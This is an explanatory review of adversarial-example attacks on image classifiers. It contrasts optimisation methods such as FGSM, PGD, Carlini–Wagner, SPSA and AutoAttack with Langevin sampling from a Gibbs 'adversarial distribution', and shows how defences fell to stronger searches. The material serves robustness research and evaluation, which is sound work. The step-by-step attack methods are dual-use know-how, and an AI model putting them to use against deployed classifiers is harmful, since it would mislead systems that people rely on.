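# Generating adversarial examples: sampling compared with optimisation

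## Adversarial examples, energies and Markov chains

An adversarial example is an input altered so that a machine-learning classifier gets it wrong, while a person still sees what was there before. It is usually a photograph with changes too faint to notice. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, dates early attacks of this kind to work by Kearns and Li in 1988 and to attacks on spam filters in 2004. In 2013 two groups independently found that gradient-based search defeats neural networks. *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, by one of those groups (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013), named the phenomenon. Most attacks since then have used optimisation to search for a single altered input. Other researchers write the attacker's aims as a probability distribution and draw inputs from it.

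Ordinary noise reduces a classifier's accuracy less than adversarial distortions do. On handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1, Szegedy and colleagues reduced a small network's accuracy to zero with distortions of about 0.06 per pixel. When Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable, the classifier still got half of them right.

A targeted attack tries to make the model give a specific wrong label that the attacker chose. For example, Szegedy and colleagues made AlexNet, an image classifier, identify a series of unrelated pictures as ostriches. An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong label. Attacks also differ in what the attacker can see. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model fully and can compute its gradients, which measure how its outputs respond to a tiny change in each pixel. In a black-box attack, the attacker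 has no gradients and can at most query the model and read its outputs, which may include the model's confidences or be only its final label.

An attacker without access to the target model can also build an example against another model and hope it fools the target too, which is called transfer. In the 2013 experiments, examples made against one linear digit classifier fooled a similar linear classifier 87.1% of the time, but a network built on an autoencoder only 9.8% of the time.

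### The constrained problem and its relaxation

Write x for the original image, x' for the altered one, t for the target label and C(x') for the label the classifier assigns. The attacker's problem is then:

minimise D(x, x') subject to C(x') = t, with every pixel of x' between 0 and 1.

For the distance D, Szegedy and colleagues used the Euclidean length of the change, written L2. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, also built attacks for L0, the number of altered pixels, and L∞, the largest change to any pixel. They acknowledged that none of the three measures human perception perfectly.

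The awkward part is the condition C(x') = t. A label jumps from one value to another, so it offers no slope to follow. Szegedy and colleagues therefore replaced the condition with a penalty: a smooth attack loss f that is small when the classifier gives the target label. They minimised a weighted sum of distance and loss, and searched for a weight at which the result really did change the label. They put the weight on the distance; Carlini and Wagner put it on the loss. Zhang, Zhang and Wischik (2023), in *Constructing Semantics-Aware Adversarial Examples with a Probabilistic Perspective*, keep a weight on each, which covers both conventions:

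L = c1·D(x, x') + c2·f(x', t), again with pixels between 0 and 1.

Carlini and Wagner call the original problem and its relaxation equivalent, in the sense that some weight gives both the same solution. Szegedy and colleagues claim an exact solution only for convex losses, where every local minimum is also a global one, and a neural network's loss is not convex. This more cautious claim is the one to rely on in practice, because even with the right weight, a gradient method may stop at a local minimum that is not global.

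On MNIST, the standard set of handwritten digits, Carlini and Wagner varied the weight on the loss from 0.01 to 100. The attack rarely succeeded when the weight was below 0.1. Above 1 it always succeeded, but the adversarial examples were farther from the originals. They used binary search to find the smallest weight that works.

### Two attack losses, worked through

A classifier of this kind computes one raw number, called a logit, for each class. The softmax function exponentiates each logit and divides it by the sum of the exponentials, so that the results can serve as probabilities. Suppose the classes are cat, dog and fox, the logits are 2, 1 and 0, and the attacker wants the classifier to output "dog". The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, their sum is 11.11, and the probabilities are 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090.

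Cross-entropy, the loss that Szegedy and colleagues used, is the negative natural logarithm of the target's probability. In this example, it is −ln 0.245, or about 1.41. The Carlini–Wagner margin is the largest logit among the other classes minus the target's logit, or zero if that difference is negative. Here it is 2 − 1 = 1.

The margin and cross-entropy behave differently once the attack succeeds. If an alteration changes the logits to 1, 2 and 0, "dog" wins and the margin drops to zero, so from then on only the distance term has any effect. Cross-entropy is still 0.41 and keeps falling as the classifier's confidence in "dog" increases. Attackers sometimes want that confidence, and Carlini and Wagner include a setting for this that lets the margin fall a set amount below zero.

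They tested seven losses on 1,000 random instances and called cross-entropy the worst, which their own results don't fully support. With randomly chosen targets and the method of enforcing pixel limits that they adopted for their L2 attack, cross-entropy succeeded every time, at an average L2 distance of 4.35, compared with 3.47 for the margin loss. Three other losses, all computed from softmax probabilities, succeeded on only 44% to 55% of instances. Such losses are hard to optimise partly because the target's probability barely changes near the original image and then rises steeply, so no single weighting constant suits the whole path. For one of these losses, the constant averaged about a million.

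### Energy, the Gibbs distribution and temperature

The step from minimising L to drawing samples goes through a notion borrowed from physics. An energy is any function E that assigns low values to likely inputs. Dai and Du (2026), in *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning*, define the matching density as

p(x) = exp(−E(x)) / Z,

where the normalising constant Z is the integral of exp(−E) over all inputs and makes the total probability 1. This is a Gibbs distribution, which physicists also call a Boltzmann distribution.

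Suppose three possible inputs A, B and C have energies 0, 1 and 2. Their weights are 1, 0.368 and 0.135, which sum to Z = 1.503, so their probabilities are 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. These match the earlier softmax figures because a softmax is a Gibbs distribution over classes whose energies are the negated logits. Adding 5 to every energy would change Z but not the probabilities.

With three inputs, Z is quick to compute. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, and even if each could only be black or white, Z would be a sum of about 10^236 terms. Methods that sample from a Gibbs distribution therefore have to work without computing Z.

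Temperature, written τ, divides the energy, so the density becomes proportional to exp(−E/τ). At τ = 2 the three probabilities flatten to 0.506, 0.307 and 0.186. At τ = 0.5 they sharpen to 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016, and as τ approaches zero all the probability concentrates on A, which has the lowest energy. Simulated annealing, an optimisation method, uses this by lowering the temperature gradually (*Restricted Boltzmann Machine and Deep Belief Network*, 2021). Many papers leave τ out, since rescaling the energy has the same effect.

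For attacks, that last convention hides the fact that a sampler's target depends on the absolute size of c1 and c2, while an optimiser's depends only on their ratio. Multiplying both weights by ten leaves the lowest point of L where it was, but has the same effect on the Gibbs distribution built on L as dividing its temperature by ten. As Dai and Du point out, a density also requires a finite Z, whereas minimising an energy requires only that a minimum exist. Here the limits on pixel values keep Z finite, provided L itself stays finite.

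### Multiplying distributions

L is the sum of two terms, one for each of the attacker's goals. Adding energies means multiplying densities, because exp(−E1 − E2) is exp(−E1) times exp(−E2). In *Products of Experts*, Hinton proposed building models by multiplying several distributions, which he called experts, and renormalising. Each expert can enforce a single constraint, and an input that violates it gets a low probability however well it satisfies the others.

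Two one-dimensional Gaussians show the arithmetic. The first has mean 0 and variance 1, so its energy is x²/2. The second has mean 3 and variance 1/2, so its energy is (x − 3)². The sum is

x²/2 + (x − 3)² = 1.5(x − 2)² + 3.

Z absorbs the constant 3, leaving a Gaussian with mean 2 and variance 1/3. It is narrower than either factor, and its mean is closer to that of the factor with the smaller variance. At x = 0, the first expert's mean, the product's density is about 1/400 of its peak. A mixture, which averages the two densities, would keep substantial probability around both means.

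Doubling the weight on the first energy gives x² + (x − 3)², the energy of a Gaussian with mean 1.5 and variance 1/4. The peak moves towards the expert with the larger weight, and the whole distribution narrows. Dai and Du describe each weight as an inverse temperature for its own component, and add that energies from separate sources share no common scale, so someone has to choose the weights. The adversarial distribution is a product of this kind, with one factor for the classifier and one for closeness to the original.

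A product of distributions is hard to sample from, even though it is easy to write down. Hinton (2002), in *Training Products of Experts by Minimizing Contrastive Divergence*, describes the most literal procedure for discrete data, which is to sample from each expert independently and repeat until all the samples are identical. He judged this typically very inefficient. The region where the experts agree can be tiny and may lie far from the usual samples of any one expert.

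### Markov chains and the Metropolis–Hastings rule

A Markov chain is a sequence of points in which a random rule chooses each point using only the one before it. A distribution is stationary for the chain if applying the rule to a point drawn from it gives a point that follows the same distribution. In Markov chain Monte Carlo, we choose a distribution, find a rule that keeps it stationary, run the chain, and treat its later points as approximate samples from that distribution.

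The Metropolis–Hastings rule supplies such a chain for almost any density. From the current point x, propose a random point x'. If the proposal is symmetric, meaning that a move from x to x' is as likely to come up as the reverse, accept it with probability

min(1, exp(E(x) − E(x'))).

If the move is rejected, the chain stays at x, which counts as another sample. If the proposal favours some directions, the exponential is multiplied by the probability of proposing the reverse move divided by the probability of proposing the move itself. Z cancels because the rule uses the ratio of two densities that share it.

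In the earlier example, A, B and C have energies 0, 1 and 2. Each proposal picks one of the other two points at random. The chain accepts every move to lower energy. From A, it accepts a move to B with probability 0.368 and a move to C with probability 0.135. If the chain starts at C, the least likely of the three points, its probability of being at each point changes as follows.

| Steps taken | A | B | C |
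|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.624 | 0.250 | 0.126 |
| 3 | 0.655 | 0.257 | 0.088 |
| Gibbs distribution | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 |

The Gibbs distribution is stationary because the chain moves equally often in both directions between every pair of points. At stationarity, the chain is at A 66.5% of the time and moves from there to B with probability 0.184, so moves from A to B make up 12.2% of all steps. It is at B 24.5% of the time and moves to A with probability 0.5, so moves from B to A also make up 12.2%. A descent method that started at C would go to A and stop. When the chain is at A, it leaves on about one step in four, and these departures give B and C their share of the samples.

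The guarantee holds only if the proposals can reach every region that has positive probability and the chain runs for long enough. Users commonly discard an initial stretch, the warm-up, because it still reflects the starting point. A chain on three points needs only a few steps. *A Conceptual Introduction to Hamiltonian Monte Carlo* (Betancourt, 2017) shows that proposals that ignore the energy work poorly in spaces with many dimensions, because the acceptance rule rejects nearly all long moves and short moves explore the space slowly. Samplers for images therefore use the gradient of the energy to guide their moves.

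### Three things called sampling

Papers on adversarial examples use the word "sampling" for procedures that have little in common beyond a random number generator.

Optimisers use randomness to avoid getting stuck. Carlini and Wagner start gradient descent from several random points near the original image. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) restarts PGD, which repeats a gradient step and a return to the allowed set, from many random points around each image. In *Understanding Sensitivity of Differential Attention through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness* (2025), three random starts per input raised the success rate on all four image collections tested. *WITCHcraft* (2019) randomises the search itself by giving each pixel its own random step size. These runs return varied results, but no specified target density sets how often they end in a particular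 local minimum. That frequency depends on the starting points, the step sizes and the stopping rule.

Black-box attackers cannot compute the model's gradient, so they use random draws to estimate it. In one common scheme, the attacker shifts the image slightly along a random direction and then the opposite way, queries the model both times, and uses the difference between the outputs to estimate the slope in that direction. The average over many directions approximates the gradient. The attacker then discards the directions and uses the estimated gradient in an ordinary optimiser to search for an adversarial example.

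The third use, and the alternative to optimisation here, is drawing from a stated density, such as one proportional to exp(−L/τ). This can look very like noisy optimisation, since Langevin Monte Carlo, for instance, also adds noise to gradient steps. But each Langevin step of size η down the gradient of the energy adds Gaussian noise with a variance of exactly 2η in every coordinate. If the steps are small enough, the chain then approximates the Gibbs distribution. Changing the ratio of noise variance to step size would make it approximate a different distribution, or none that anyone has written down.

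Szegedy and colleagues described adversarial examples as pockets that random sampling around an image rarely hits, and their noise experiment supports this. The noise in that experiment did not depend on the classifier. A density built on L concentrates on the pockets when c2 is large enough, so the difficulty is then to run a Markov chain that reaches them.

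## The case for optimisation: find the worst input

A claim that a classifier is robust covers every input in some allowed set. The set usually contains all images that differ from the original by at most ε in any pixel, where ε is often 8/255 (eight brightness steps in an ordinary image file). If even one image in the set changes the classifier's answer, the claim is false for that original. Someone testing the claim therefore looks for the worst input in the set rather than a typical one.

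Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, call the quantity to measure the adversarial risk:

adversarial risk = average over test images x of [the maximum loss over all allowed x'].

The loss is the classifier's training loss, which is high when the classifier gets the label wrong. For a neural network, finding the exact maximum is usually infeasible. But any attack produces some allowed x', and the loss there can't exceed the maximum, so every attack gives a lower bound on the risk.

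Attacks give only an upper bound on robust accuracy, the share of test images that the classifier still gets right under attack. Suppose it labels 90 of 100 images correctly, one attack breaks 30 of those, and a second breaks 35. Robust accuracy is then at most 55%. If the two attacks together break 40 different images, it is at most 50%. Another attack can lower this bound but never raise it, and a weak attack leaves it too high, making the classifier look more robust than it is. Average risk on ordinary inputs is easier to measure, because a held-out test set estimates it without bias.

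### One step: the fast gradient sign method

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) starts with a linear classifier, whose output is a weighted sum of the pixels. If no pixel may change by more than ε, the most damaging change moves every pixel by exactly ε, up or down according to the sign of its weight. With n pixels and weights of average size m, the output shifts by ε·m·n. For 784 pixels, ε = 0.1 and m = 0.05, the shift is 3.92. If each pixel moved by ε in a random direction instead, the contributions would mostly cancel. With weights of equal size, the typical shift would be 28 times smaller (the square root of 784), or 0.14.

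A neural network isn't linear, but its gradient gives a linear approximation near the original image. The fast gradient sign method, or FGSM, treats that approximation as if it held all the way to the limit:

x' = x − ε · sign(∇f(x)),

where f is the attack loss. Papers often write a plus sign, because they increase the classifier's loss instead of reducing the attacker's.

For logistic regression, FGSM finds the worst allowed input exactly, as long as ε is the only limit on the pixels. At ε = 0.25, it raised such a model's error from 1.6% to 99% on telling handwritten 3s from 7s. A deeper network misclassified 89.4% of the altered MNIST digits. Goodfellow et al. also trained networks on random noise of the same size, but most of the noisy inputs were too easy to teach the networks anything. These networks still misclassified 86% to 90% of FGSM examples, compared with 17.9% for a network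 trained on FGSM examples.

### Many steps: projected gradient descent

PGD takes smaller steps and computes a new gradient after each one:

x_(k+1) = P( x_k − η · sign(∇f(x_k)) ).

Here η is the step size and P is the projection, which moves any point outside the allowed set to the nearest point inside it. For a limit on each pixel, projection clips the values. For an L2 limit, it shrinks the whole change to the permitted length, and the step follows the gradient instead of its sign.

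Take an image with two grey pixels. The attacker may change the first by a and the second by b, each by at most 0.10 in either direction. Suppose the attack loss is

f = 0.05 − a − 0.2b + 12ab,

and the classifier errs when f is below zero. At the original image f is 0.05 and the gradient is (−1, −0.2), so both pixels should go up. FGSM raises both by 0.10 and gains nothing: f is 0.05 again, because the last term, which was zero at the start, has cancelled the improvement.

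PGD with η = 0.08 first moves to (0.08, 0.08), where f is 0.031. The gradient there is (−0.04, 0.76), so the second step raises the first pixel again but lowers the second, to reach (0.16, 0). The first change now exceeds the limit, so projection cuts it to 0.10. At (0.10, 0), f is −0.05 and the classifier gets the input wrong.

The result depends on the starting point. From (−0.05, 0.09), the same procedure goes straight to the corner (−0.10, 0.10), where f is 0.01 and every further step points outside the allowed range. An attacker who ran PGD only from there would conclude that the image was safe. Random restarts are the usual protection against this.

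Momentum carries part of the previous move into the next one, which reduces zigzagging and can take the search past shallow dips. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, use it in Auto-PGD, where each move is three quarters of the new step plus a quarter of the previous move. Their main change is to the step size, which starts at 2ε, large enough to cross the whole allowed set. The algorithm halves the step size at fixed checkpoints if fewer than three quarters of the recent steps improved the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving. It then resumes from the best point so far.

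Auto-PGD with cross-entropy reduced average robust accuracy across 43 defended models to 54.00%, compared with 54.84% for the fixed-step version that was most often strongest. Switching Auto-PGD from cross-entropy to the Carlini–Wagner margin loss lowered the average to 49.46%, so changing the loss mattered more than refining the steps.

Cross-entropy can fail because of rounding. Suppose "cat" is the correct answer and the logits for cat, dog and fox are 2, 1 and 0. Multiplying all logits by 200 doesn't change the classifier's answer on any image. But in 32-bit arithmetic the probability of "cat" now rounds to exactly 1 and the others to 0, so the gradient of cross-entropy is zero and PGD makes no progress. Croce and Hein therefore divide the margin by the gap between the largest and third-largest logits, which gives (2 − 1)/(2 − 0) = 0.5 both before and after the multiplication. On one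 model for CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, Auto-PGD left an accuracy of 89.48% with cross-entropy and 0% with a targeted version of the new loss.

### The nearest error

PGD looks for an error within a fixed distance, whereas the Carlini–Wagner attack minimises its weighted sum of distance and margin to look for the nearest error. The attack writes each pixel as (tanh(w) + 1)/2, which lies between 0 and 1 for any real number w. An ordinary optimiser can then adjust the w's freely, with no projection. The binary search for the weight repeats the whole optimisation several times, which makes the attack slow.

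In return, an error found at distance 0.4 shows that the classifier fails on that image for every limit of 0.4 or more. The distances found for all the test images therefore give an upper bound on robust accuracy at every limit, whereas PGD has to run again for each one. The bound may be too high, because the attack may miss closer errors.

### Searching with queries alone

An attacker who can only query the model can still use gradient descent by estimating the gradient. Uesato and colleagues do this with a method called SPSA, which estimates slopes along random directions. Each direction changes every pixel by the same small amount δ, some upwards and the rest downwards.

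The two-pixel example shows how this recovers a gradient. With δ = 0.01 at the original image, raising both pixels and then lowering both gives a slope of −1.2, which contributes (−1.2, −1.2). Raising the first while lowering the second, and then the reverse, gives −0.8 and contributes (−0.8, 0.8). The average of the two contributions is (−1, −0.2), exactly the true gradient, and finding it takes four queries. A colour photograph has thousands of pixels, so an attacker can try only a small fraction of the possible directions and gets a noisy estimate. NES (natural evolution strategies) is similar but draws its directions from a Gaussian. After either estimate, the attacker takes a step and projects, as in PGD.

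Other query attacks do not use gradients. SimBA tries directions in random order, where each direction is a single pixel or a simple wave pattern. It takes a small step one way, then the other, and keeps whichever lowers the model's confidence in the correct label. Square Attack changes randomly placed square patches and keeps a change only if the attack loss falls. This acceptance rule makes Square Attack an optimiser, whereas a Metropolis–Hastings chain with the same proposals would sometimes accept a worse image, at a rate that depends on the temperature.

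A simple search such as Square Attack can beat gradient-based attacks. Croce and Hein ran it and three gradient-based attacks on nine defended MNIST models, and Square Attack did at least as well as the other three on every model.

### Defences that fell to a better search

After 2014, researchers published many defences that seemed to stop the standard attacks. Some relied on gradient masking. Adversarial examples still existed near the original inputs, but the model's gradients were missing, tiny or too noisy to guide an attacker to them. Uesato and his co-authors, then at DeepMind, rebuilt five of these defences and attacked them again. Four had first been tested mainly on transferred examples, which are made against an undefended model or a stand-in for the defended one. The fifth, adversarial training, generates adversarial examples throughout training and teaches the model to classify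 them correctly.

| Defence | Accuracy under the earlier kind of test | Stronger search | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression before classifying | 15% | SPSA through the compression step | 0% |
| PixelDefend, which moves images towards ones a generative model finds likely | 75% | SPSA through the whole system | about 10% |
| A network that removes adversarial noise | 75% | PGD on this network and the classifier together | 0% |
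| Random resizing and padding | 36% | Gradient steps over many random resizings | about 1% |
| Adversarial training | 47% (PGD) | SPSA | 51% |

The noise-removing network had won a competition against more than 100 attacks, none of which had access to it. PGD, an existing algorithm, defeated it when run on the complete system.

The same experiments broke a detector that flagged images with low likelihood under PixelCNN, a generative model. With the threshold set to flag 1% of ordinary images, the detector caught 99.7% of PGD examples. The attackers then added the negative log-likelihood to the attack loss as a penalty and ran PGD on the sum. The new examples fooled the classifier and had higher likelihoods than the original photographs, and the detector caught none of them.

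Adversarial training was the exception. SPSA did slightly worse against it than PGD, and succeeded where PGD failed on only 0.2% of images. Uesato and his colleagues took this as evidence, though "far from conclusive", that PGD is close to the best possible attack on networks with useful gradients.

### AutoAttack and RobustBench

After defences were broken, researchers published advice on how to test them. In a 2019 checklist, summarised in *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026), Carlini and colleagues advised evaluators to adapt their attacks to the defence, use several kinds of attack and check that each has converged. Croce and Hein found that even papers that tried to follow such guidelines could get their evaluations wrong, so they wanted a test that needed no tuning.

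Their answer, AutoAttack, runs four attacks with fixed settings:

- Auto-PGD with cross-entropy;
- Auto-PGD with the rescaled margin, aimed at nine wrong labels in turn;
- FAB, which uses gradients to look for the nearest error;
- Square Attack, with 5,000 queries per image.

An image counts as broken if any of the four attacks succeeds. Combining them matters because each does worse than the best attack on at least one model. On its worst model, cross-entropy Auto-PGD left accuracy 89 points higher than the best attack did. The largest gap was 70 points for Square Attack, 59 for FAB and under 12 for Auto-PGD with the rescaled margin.

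AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the published figure for 48 of 49 deterministic models, and in 13 cases the difference was more than ten points. For the remaining model, its result was within 0.03 points of the published figure, which had taken 180 restarts of PGD.

*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues) ranks defended models by this test. It excludes models that lack useful gradients, make random choices or run an optimisation loop when classifying, because such defences often hinder gradient attacks without adding much robustness. It also invites attacks designed for a particular model, and ranks each model by the lowest accuracy anyone has found.

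In April 2026, the top CIFAR-10 entry on RobustBench had a robust accuracy of 73.71% at ε = 8/255. That model dates from 2024 and was trained with 300 million synthetic images. The best-known early adversarially trained network, from 2017, scores 44.04%, and an ordinary network scores zero. Progress on the list has since stalled. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) took 98 CIFAR-10 models from it, and none is newer than 2024.

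Other papers report better results. *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025) reports 74.97% under AutoAttack with a model that was not on the April 2026 leaderboard. On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) reports 71.0%, compared with 59.68% for the best model that RobustBench offers for download.

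Making a model robust also lowers its accuracy on unaltered images. Bunzel could compare 41 of the CIFAR-10 models with ordinarily trained networks of exactly the same design, and the robust models were 7.9 percentage points less accurate on average.

### What a failed search is worth

All these figures are upper bounds. A failed attack alone doesn't prove that no adversarial example exists, because the search may have stopped at a local minimum and missed one elsewhere in the allowed set. (Papers that maximise the classifier's loss call the same problem non-concave.) Uesato and colleagues define a model's obscurity to an attack as its true adversarial risk minus the risk that the attack measures, a difference nobody can compute directly. Researchers also use the measured risk to guide their work on defences, and a model that only hinders the attack's search can score as well as one that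 is robust.

Restarts help if the region of starting points that leads to an error isn't too small. If one random start in ten leads to the error, 50 restarts will miss it only about 0.5% of the time, but if only one in 10,000 does, they will miss it about 99.5% of the time. PGD runs on adversarially trained networks tend to end at similar losses, which makes it less likely that they missed a much worse input but doesn't rule it out.

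Attacks adapted to the defence have shown that AutoAttack can still overestimate a model's robustness. MeanSparse, which suppresses small variations in a trained network's internal signals, had 75.28% accuracy under AutoAttack and would have led the RobustBench list. An attack that replaced the suppression step with a smoother one when computing gradients lowered its accuracy to 73.10%, just below the leader's. Another model's accuracy fell from 71.28% to 64.20% when attackers added examples made against the network it was built on.

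Formal verification computes bounds on the network's outputs over the whole allowed set to try to prove that the label can't change. The share of images with such a proof is a lower bound on robust accuracy, while accuracy under attack is an upper bound. For one CIFAR-10 model on the leaderboard, the bounds are 32.24% and 32.64%. For an MNIST model in Croce and Hein's tests, they are 93.32% and 93.96%. Both gaps are under one percentage point, so the attacks missed almost none of the images on which these two models could be fooled.

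This is the best evidence that optimisers find the errors that exist, but it comes from unusual networks that were trained to be easy to verify. The CIFAR-10 model classifies only 44.73% of unaltered images correctly. No comparable floor is available for the leading models, and the case for their robustness rests on the failure of many different searches.

### Random exploration inside an optimiser

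In a transfer attack, the worst input for the substitute model may fail to fool the target because it is fitted too closely to the substitute. Several recent methods therefore look for flat regions, where the attack still works after small changes to the image. Images from these regions seem to depend less on the exact boundaries of one model.

One way to find these regions is to draw random points around the current image before every step, compute the gradient at each and follow the average. Niu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability by Balancing Exploration and Exploitation with Gradient-Guided Sampling*, argue that independent draws give unstable directions, so the search reaches flat regions where the attack is weak. Their method keeps the distance random but takes the direction from the previous gradient. With the attack loss as the thing to reduce, the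 i-th point around the current image x is

x_i = x − |p_i| · sign(g_(i−1)),

where p_i is uniform random noise, drawn separately for each pixel, and g_(i−1) is the gradient at the previous point. After a set number of these draws, the attacker adds up the gradients, scales the sum to a fixed size, combines it with the momentum from earlier steps and moves the image. Despite its name, the method has no target density and remains an optimiser.

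The team also considered guiding each draw by the sum of all earlier gradients, but rejected this because a few bad early draws would steer all the later ones and restrict the search for flat regions. They report that their attack transfers better than earlier attacks of this kind, including to language models that accept images.

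## The case for sampling: draw from a product of two distributions

Zhang and Wischik keep the optimiser's objective L but treat it as an energy, which defines a Gibbs distribution over images. An attacker who samples from this distribution gets a different image each time.

### One objective, two factors

At temperature 1, the Gibbs distribution built on L is

p_adv(x') ∝ exp(−L) = exp(−c1·D(x, x')) · exp(−c2·f(x', t))

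for images x' whose pixels all lie between 0 and 1. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to" and saves writing out the normalising constant. Zhang and Wischik call p_adv the adversarial distribution. The factor containing D, once normalised, is the distance distribution, which is high for images similar to the original. The factor containing f is the victim distribution, named after the victim classifier, the model under attack. It is high for images that the classifier gives the target label, whether or not they resemble the original.

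The shape of the distance distribution depends on D. With the squared L2 distance, the factor splits into one term per pixel, exp(−c1·(x'_i − x_i)²). This is a Gaussian centred on the original pixel with variance 1/(2·c1), so c1 = 50 gives a standard deviation of 0.1. L2 distance without the square doesn't give a Gaussian. With L1, the sum of the absolute changes, each pixel follows a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and longer tails than a Gaussian.

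If the Laplace and Gaussian distributions both have a standard deviation of 0.1, and we ignore the limits on pixel values, half of the Laplace changes are smaller than 0.049, compared with 0.067 for the Gaussian. But 1.4% of the Laplace changes exceed 0.3, compared with 0.27% of the Gaussian changes. L1 therefore favours images in which a few pixels change a lot and the rest hardly change.

The fixed limit that robustness benchmarks use also fits this scheme. If D is zero inside the allowed set and infinite outside it, the distance distribution is uniform over the set, and the adversarial distribution is the victim distribution restricted to that set.

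### Projected Langevin sampling

To draw from p_adv, Zhang and Wischik use Langevin Monte Carlo with a projection that keeps the pixels within their limits. Each step is

x_(k+1) = P( x_k − η·c1·∇D(x, x_k) − η·c2·∇f(x_k, t) + √(2η)·z_k ).

The gradient of D pulls the image back towards the original, and the gradient of f pushes it towards the target label. The vector z_k holds a fresh Gaussian random number for each pixel, which stops the chain from settling at a minimum. P clamps each pixel to the range from 0 to 1. PGD has a similar update, but it adds no noise, usually follows the sign of the gradient, and keeps the image close to the original through the projection instead of through D.

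A single pixel is enough to show the chain at work. Let its original value be 0.5, and suppose the classifier gives the target label when the value exceeds 0.6. Take the squared distance with c1 = 50, the attack loss f = 0.6 − x', and c2 = 10. Then

L = 50(x' − 0.5)² + 10(0.6 − x') = 50(x' − 0.6)² + 0.5.

An optimiser would return 0.6. The adversarial distribution is a Gaussian with mean 0.6 and standard deviation 0.1.

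With η = 0.001, the gradient moves the pixel a tenth of the remaining distance towards 0.6 at each step, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.045. From 0.5, the first gradient move is only 0.01, which is small compared with the noise. Over many steps the pull towards 0.6 accumulates while the noise partly cancels, and the chain settles into a distribution around 0.6 whose variance is 5% too large. Reducing η to 0.0001 cuts this error to 0.5%, but the chain then needs about ten times as many steps to cover the same distance.

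Clamping hardly matters in this example because the pixel stays away from 0 and 1. On MNIST, most background pixels start at exactly 0, and noise often pushes them below it. The clamp then returns them to exactly 0, although any single value has probability zero under the Gibbs distribution. This error also shrinks with the step size. Zhang and Wischik's pseudocode for sampling with an energy-based model leaves out the clamp.

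### Theorem 1

Zhang and Wischik's Theorem 1 connects this procedure to the older objective. It states that samples from p_adv have the same distribution as the adversarial examples that come from applying box-constrained Langevin Monte Carlo to L, where the "box" is the set of images with pixels between 0 and 1. The proof has four steps:

1. Apply the projected update to the relaxed problem, which is to minimise L over the box.
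2. Use a convergence theorem for projected Langevin algorithms to conclude that the iterates approach the Gibbs distribution proportional to exp(−L).
3. Write L as c1·D + c2·f, so that exp(−L) splits into the product of exp(−c1·D) and exp(−c2·f). These are the distance and victim distributions without their normalising constants.
4. Note that two densities proportional to the same function must be equal, since each has a total probability of 1.

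The last two steps are algebra, so the theorem depends on the convergence result, which comes from Lamperski (2020), *Projected Stochastic Gradient Langevin Algorithms for Constrained Sampling and Non-Convex Learning*. He studied a slightly more general update, with noise of variance 2η/β and a target density proportional to exp(−β·L). Setting β = 1 gives the update above.

Lamperski measured the error by the Wasserstein distance, which is the average distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. After k steps, it is at most

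A·exp(−a·η·k) + B·(η·log k)^(1/4),

where A, B and a are positive constants. The first term fades as the chain runs. The second depends on the step size and doesn't fade however long the chain runs, so "the same distribution" in Theorem 1 holds only in the limit of small steps and long chains. If the attacker fixes the number of steps T in advance and chooses η to suit, the bound falls roughly as T^(−1/4), and halving it takes more than 16 times as many steps.

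Lamperski's general estimates of A and B also grow exponentially with the squared diameter of the allowed set. For the box of possible images, the squared diameter equals the number of pixels, which is 784 on MNIST. The theorem therefore shows that the chain converges, but it doesn't give a usable number of steps.

Lamperski's theorem also assumes that the gradient of L is continuous. Squared L2 distance meets this condition, as does cross-entropy on a network with smooth units. L1 distance doesn't, because its gradient changes sign abruptly at each pixel's original value. The Carlini–Wagner margin also fails, because it has a kink where it reaches zero. So do losses computed on networks with ReLU units, which are very common, because the gradient of a ReLU jumps at zero. The theorem doesn't cover these cases, though Langevin sampling may still work in them.

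### What the victim distribution looks like

Zhang and Wischik also ran Langevin chains on the victim distribution alone, so nothing kept the samples close to an original image. The chains produced blurred digits with an ordinary MNIST classifier and clear digits with an adversarially trained one. They concluded that adversarially trained classifiers, usually called robust classifiers, depend more on what an image means.

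Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, had already found that the features robust classifiers learn match human perception better. They explain the difference with a small model. Each input has one feature that agrees with the label 95% of the time and many weak features, each drawn from a Gaussian with standard deviation 1 and a mean shifted slightly towards the label. With 10,000 weak features and a shift of 0.03, the average of the weak features gives the right label more than 99% of the time, so a classifier trained in the ordinary way relies on them. But an attacker who moves every weak feature by 0.06 towards the wrong label makes the average favour that label, which reduces accuracy to below 1%.

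A victim distribution built on that classifier contains many inputs with those tiny shifts and no visible sign of the target. Adversarial training makes the classifier rely on the one strong feature, so an input has to change noticeably before it gets the target label.

In *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) used a robust classifier to generate images. They fitted a Gaussian to the training images of each class, drew a blurry starting image from that Gaussian, and ran PGD to lower the classifier's loss for the class. Their ImageNet classifier was only 45% accurate, yet the images were varied and recognisable.

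Those images scored well on one standard measure of image quality and poorly on another. Their Inception Score, which is higher for images that another classifier labels confidently, was 259, compared with 233 for BigGAN, a leading image generator of the time. Their Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images, was much worse, at 36.0 compared with BigGAN's 7.4 (lower is better). Santurkar and colleagues suspect that the Inception Score is inflated, because their images are in effect adversarial examples, which often transfer to other classifiers.

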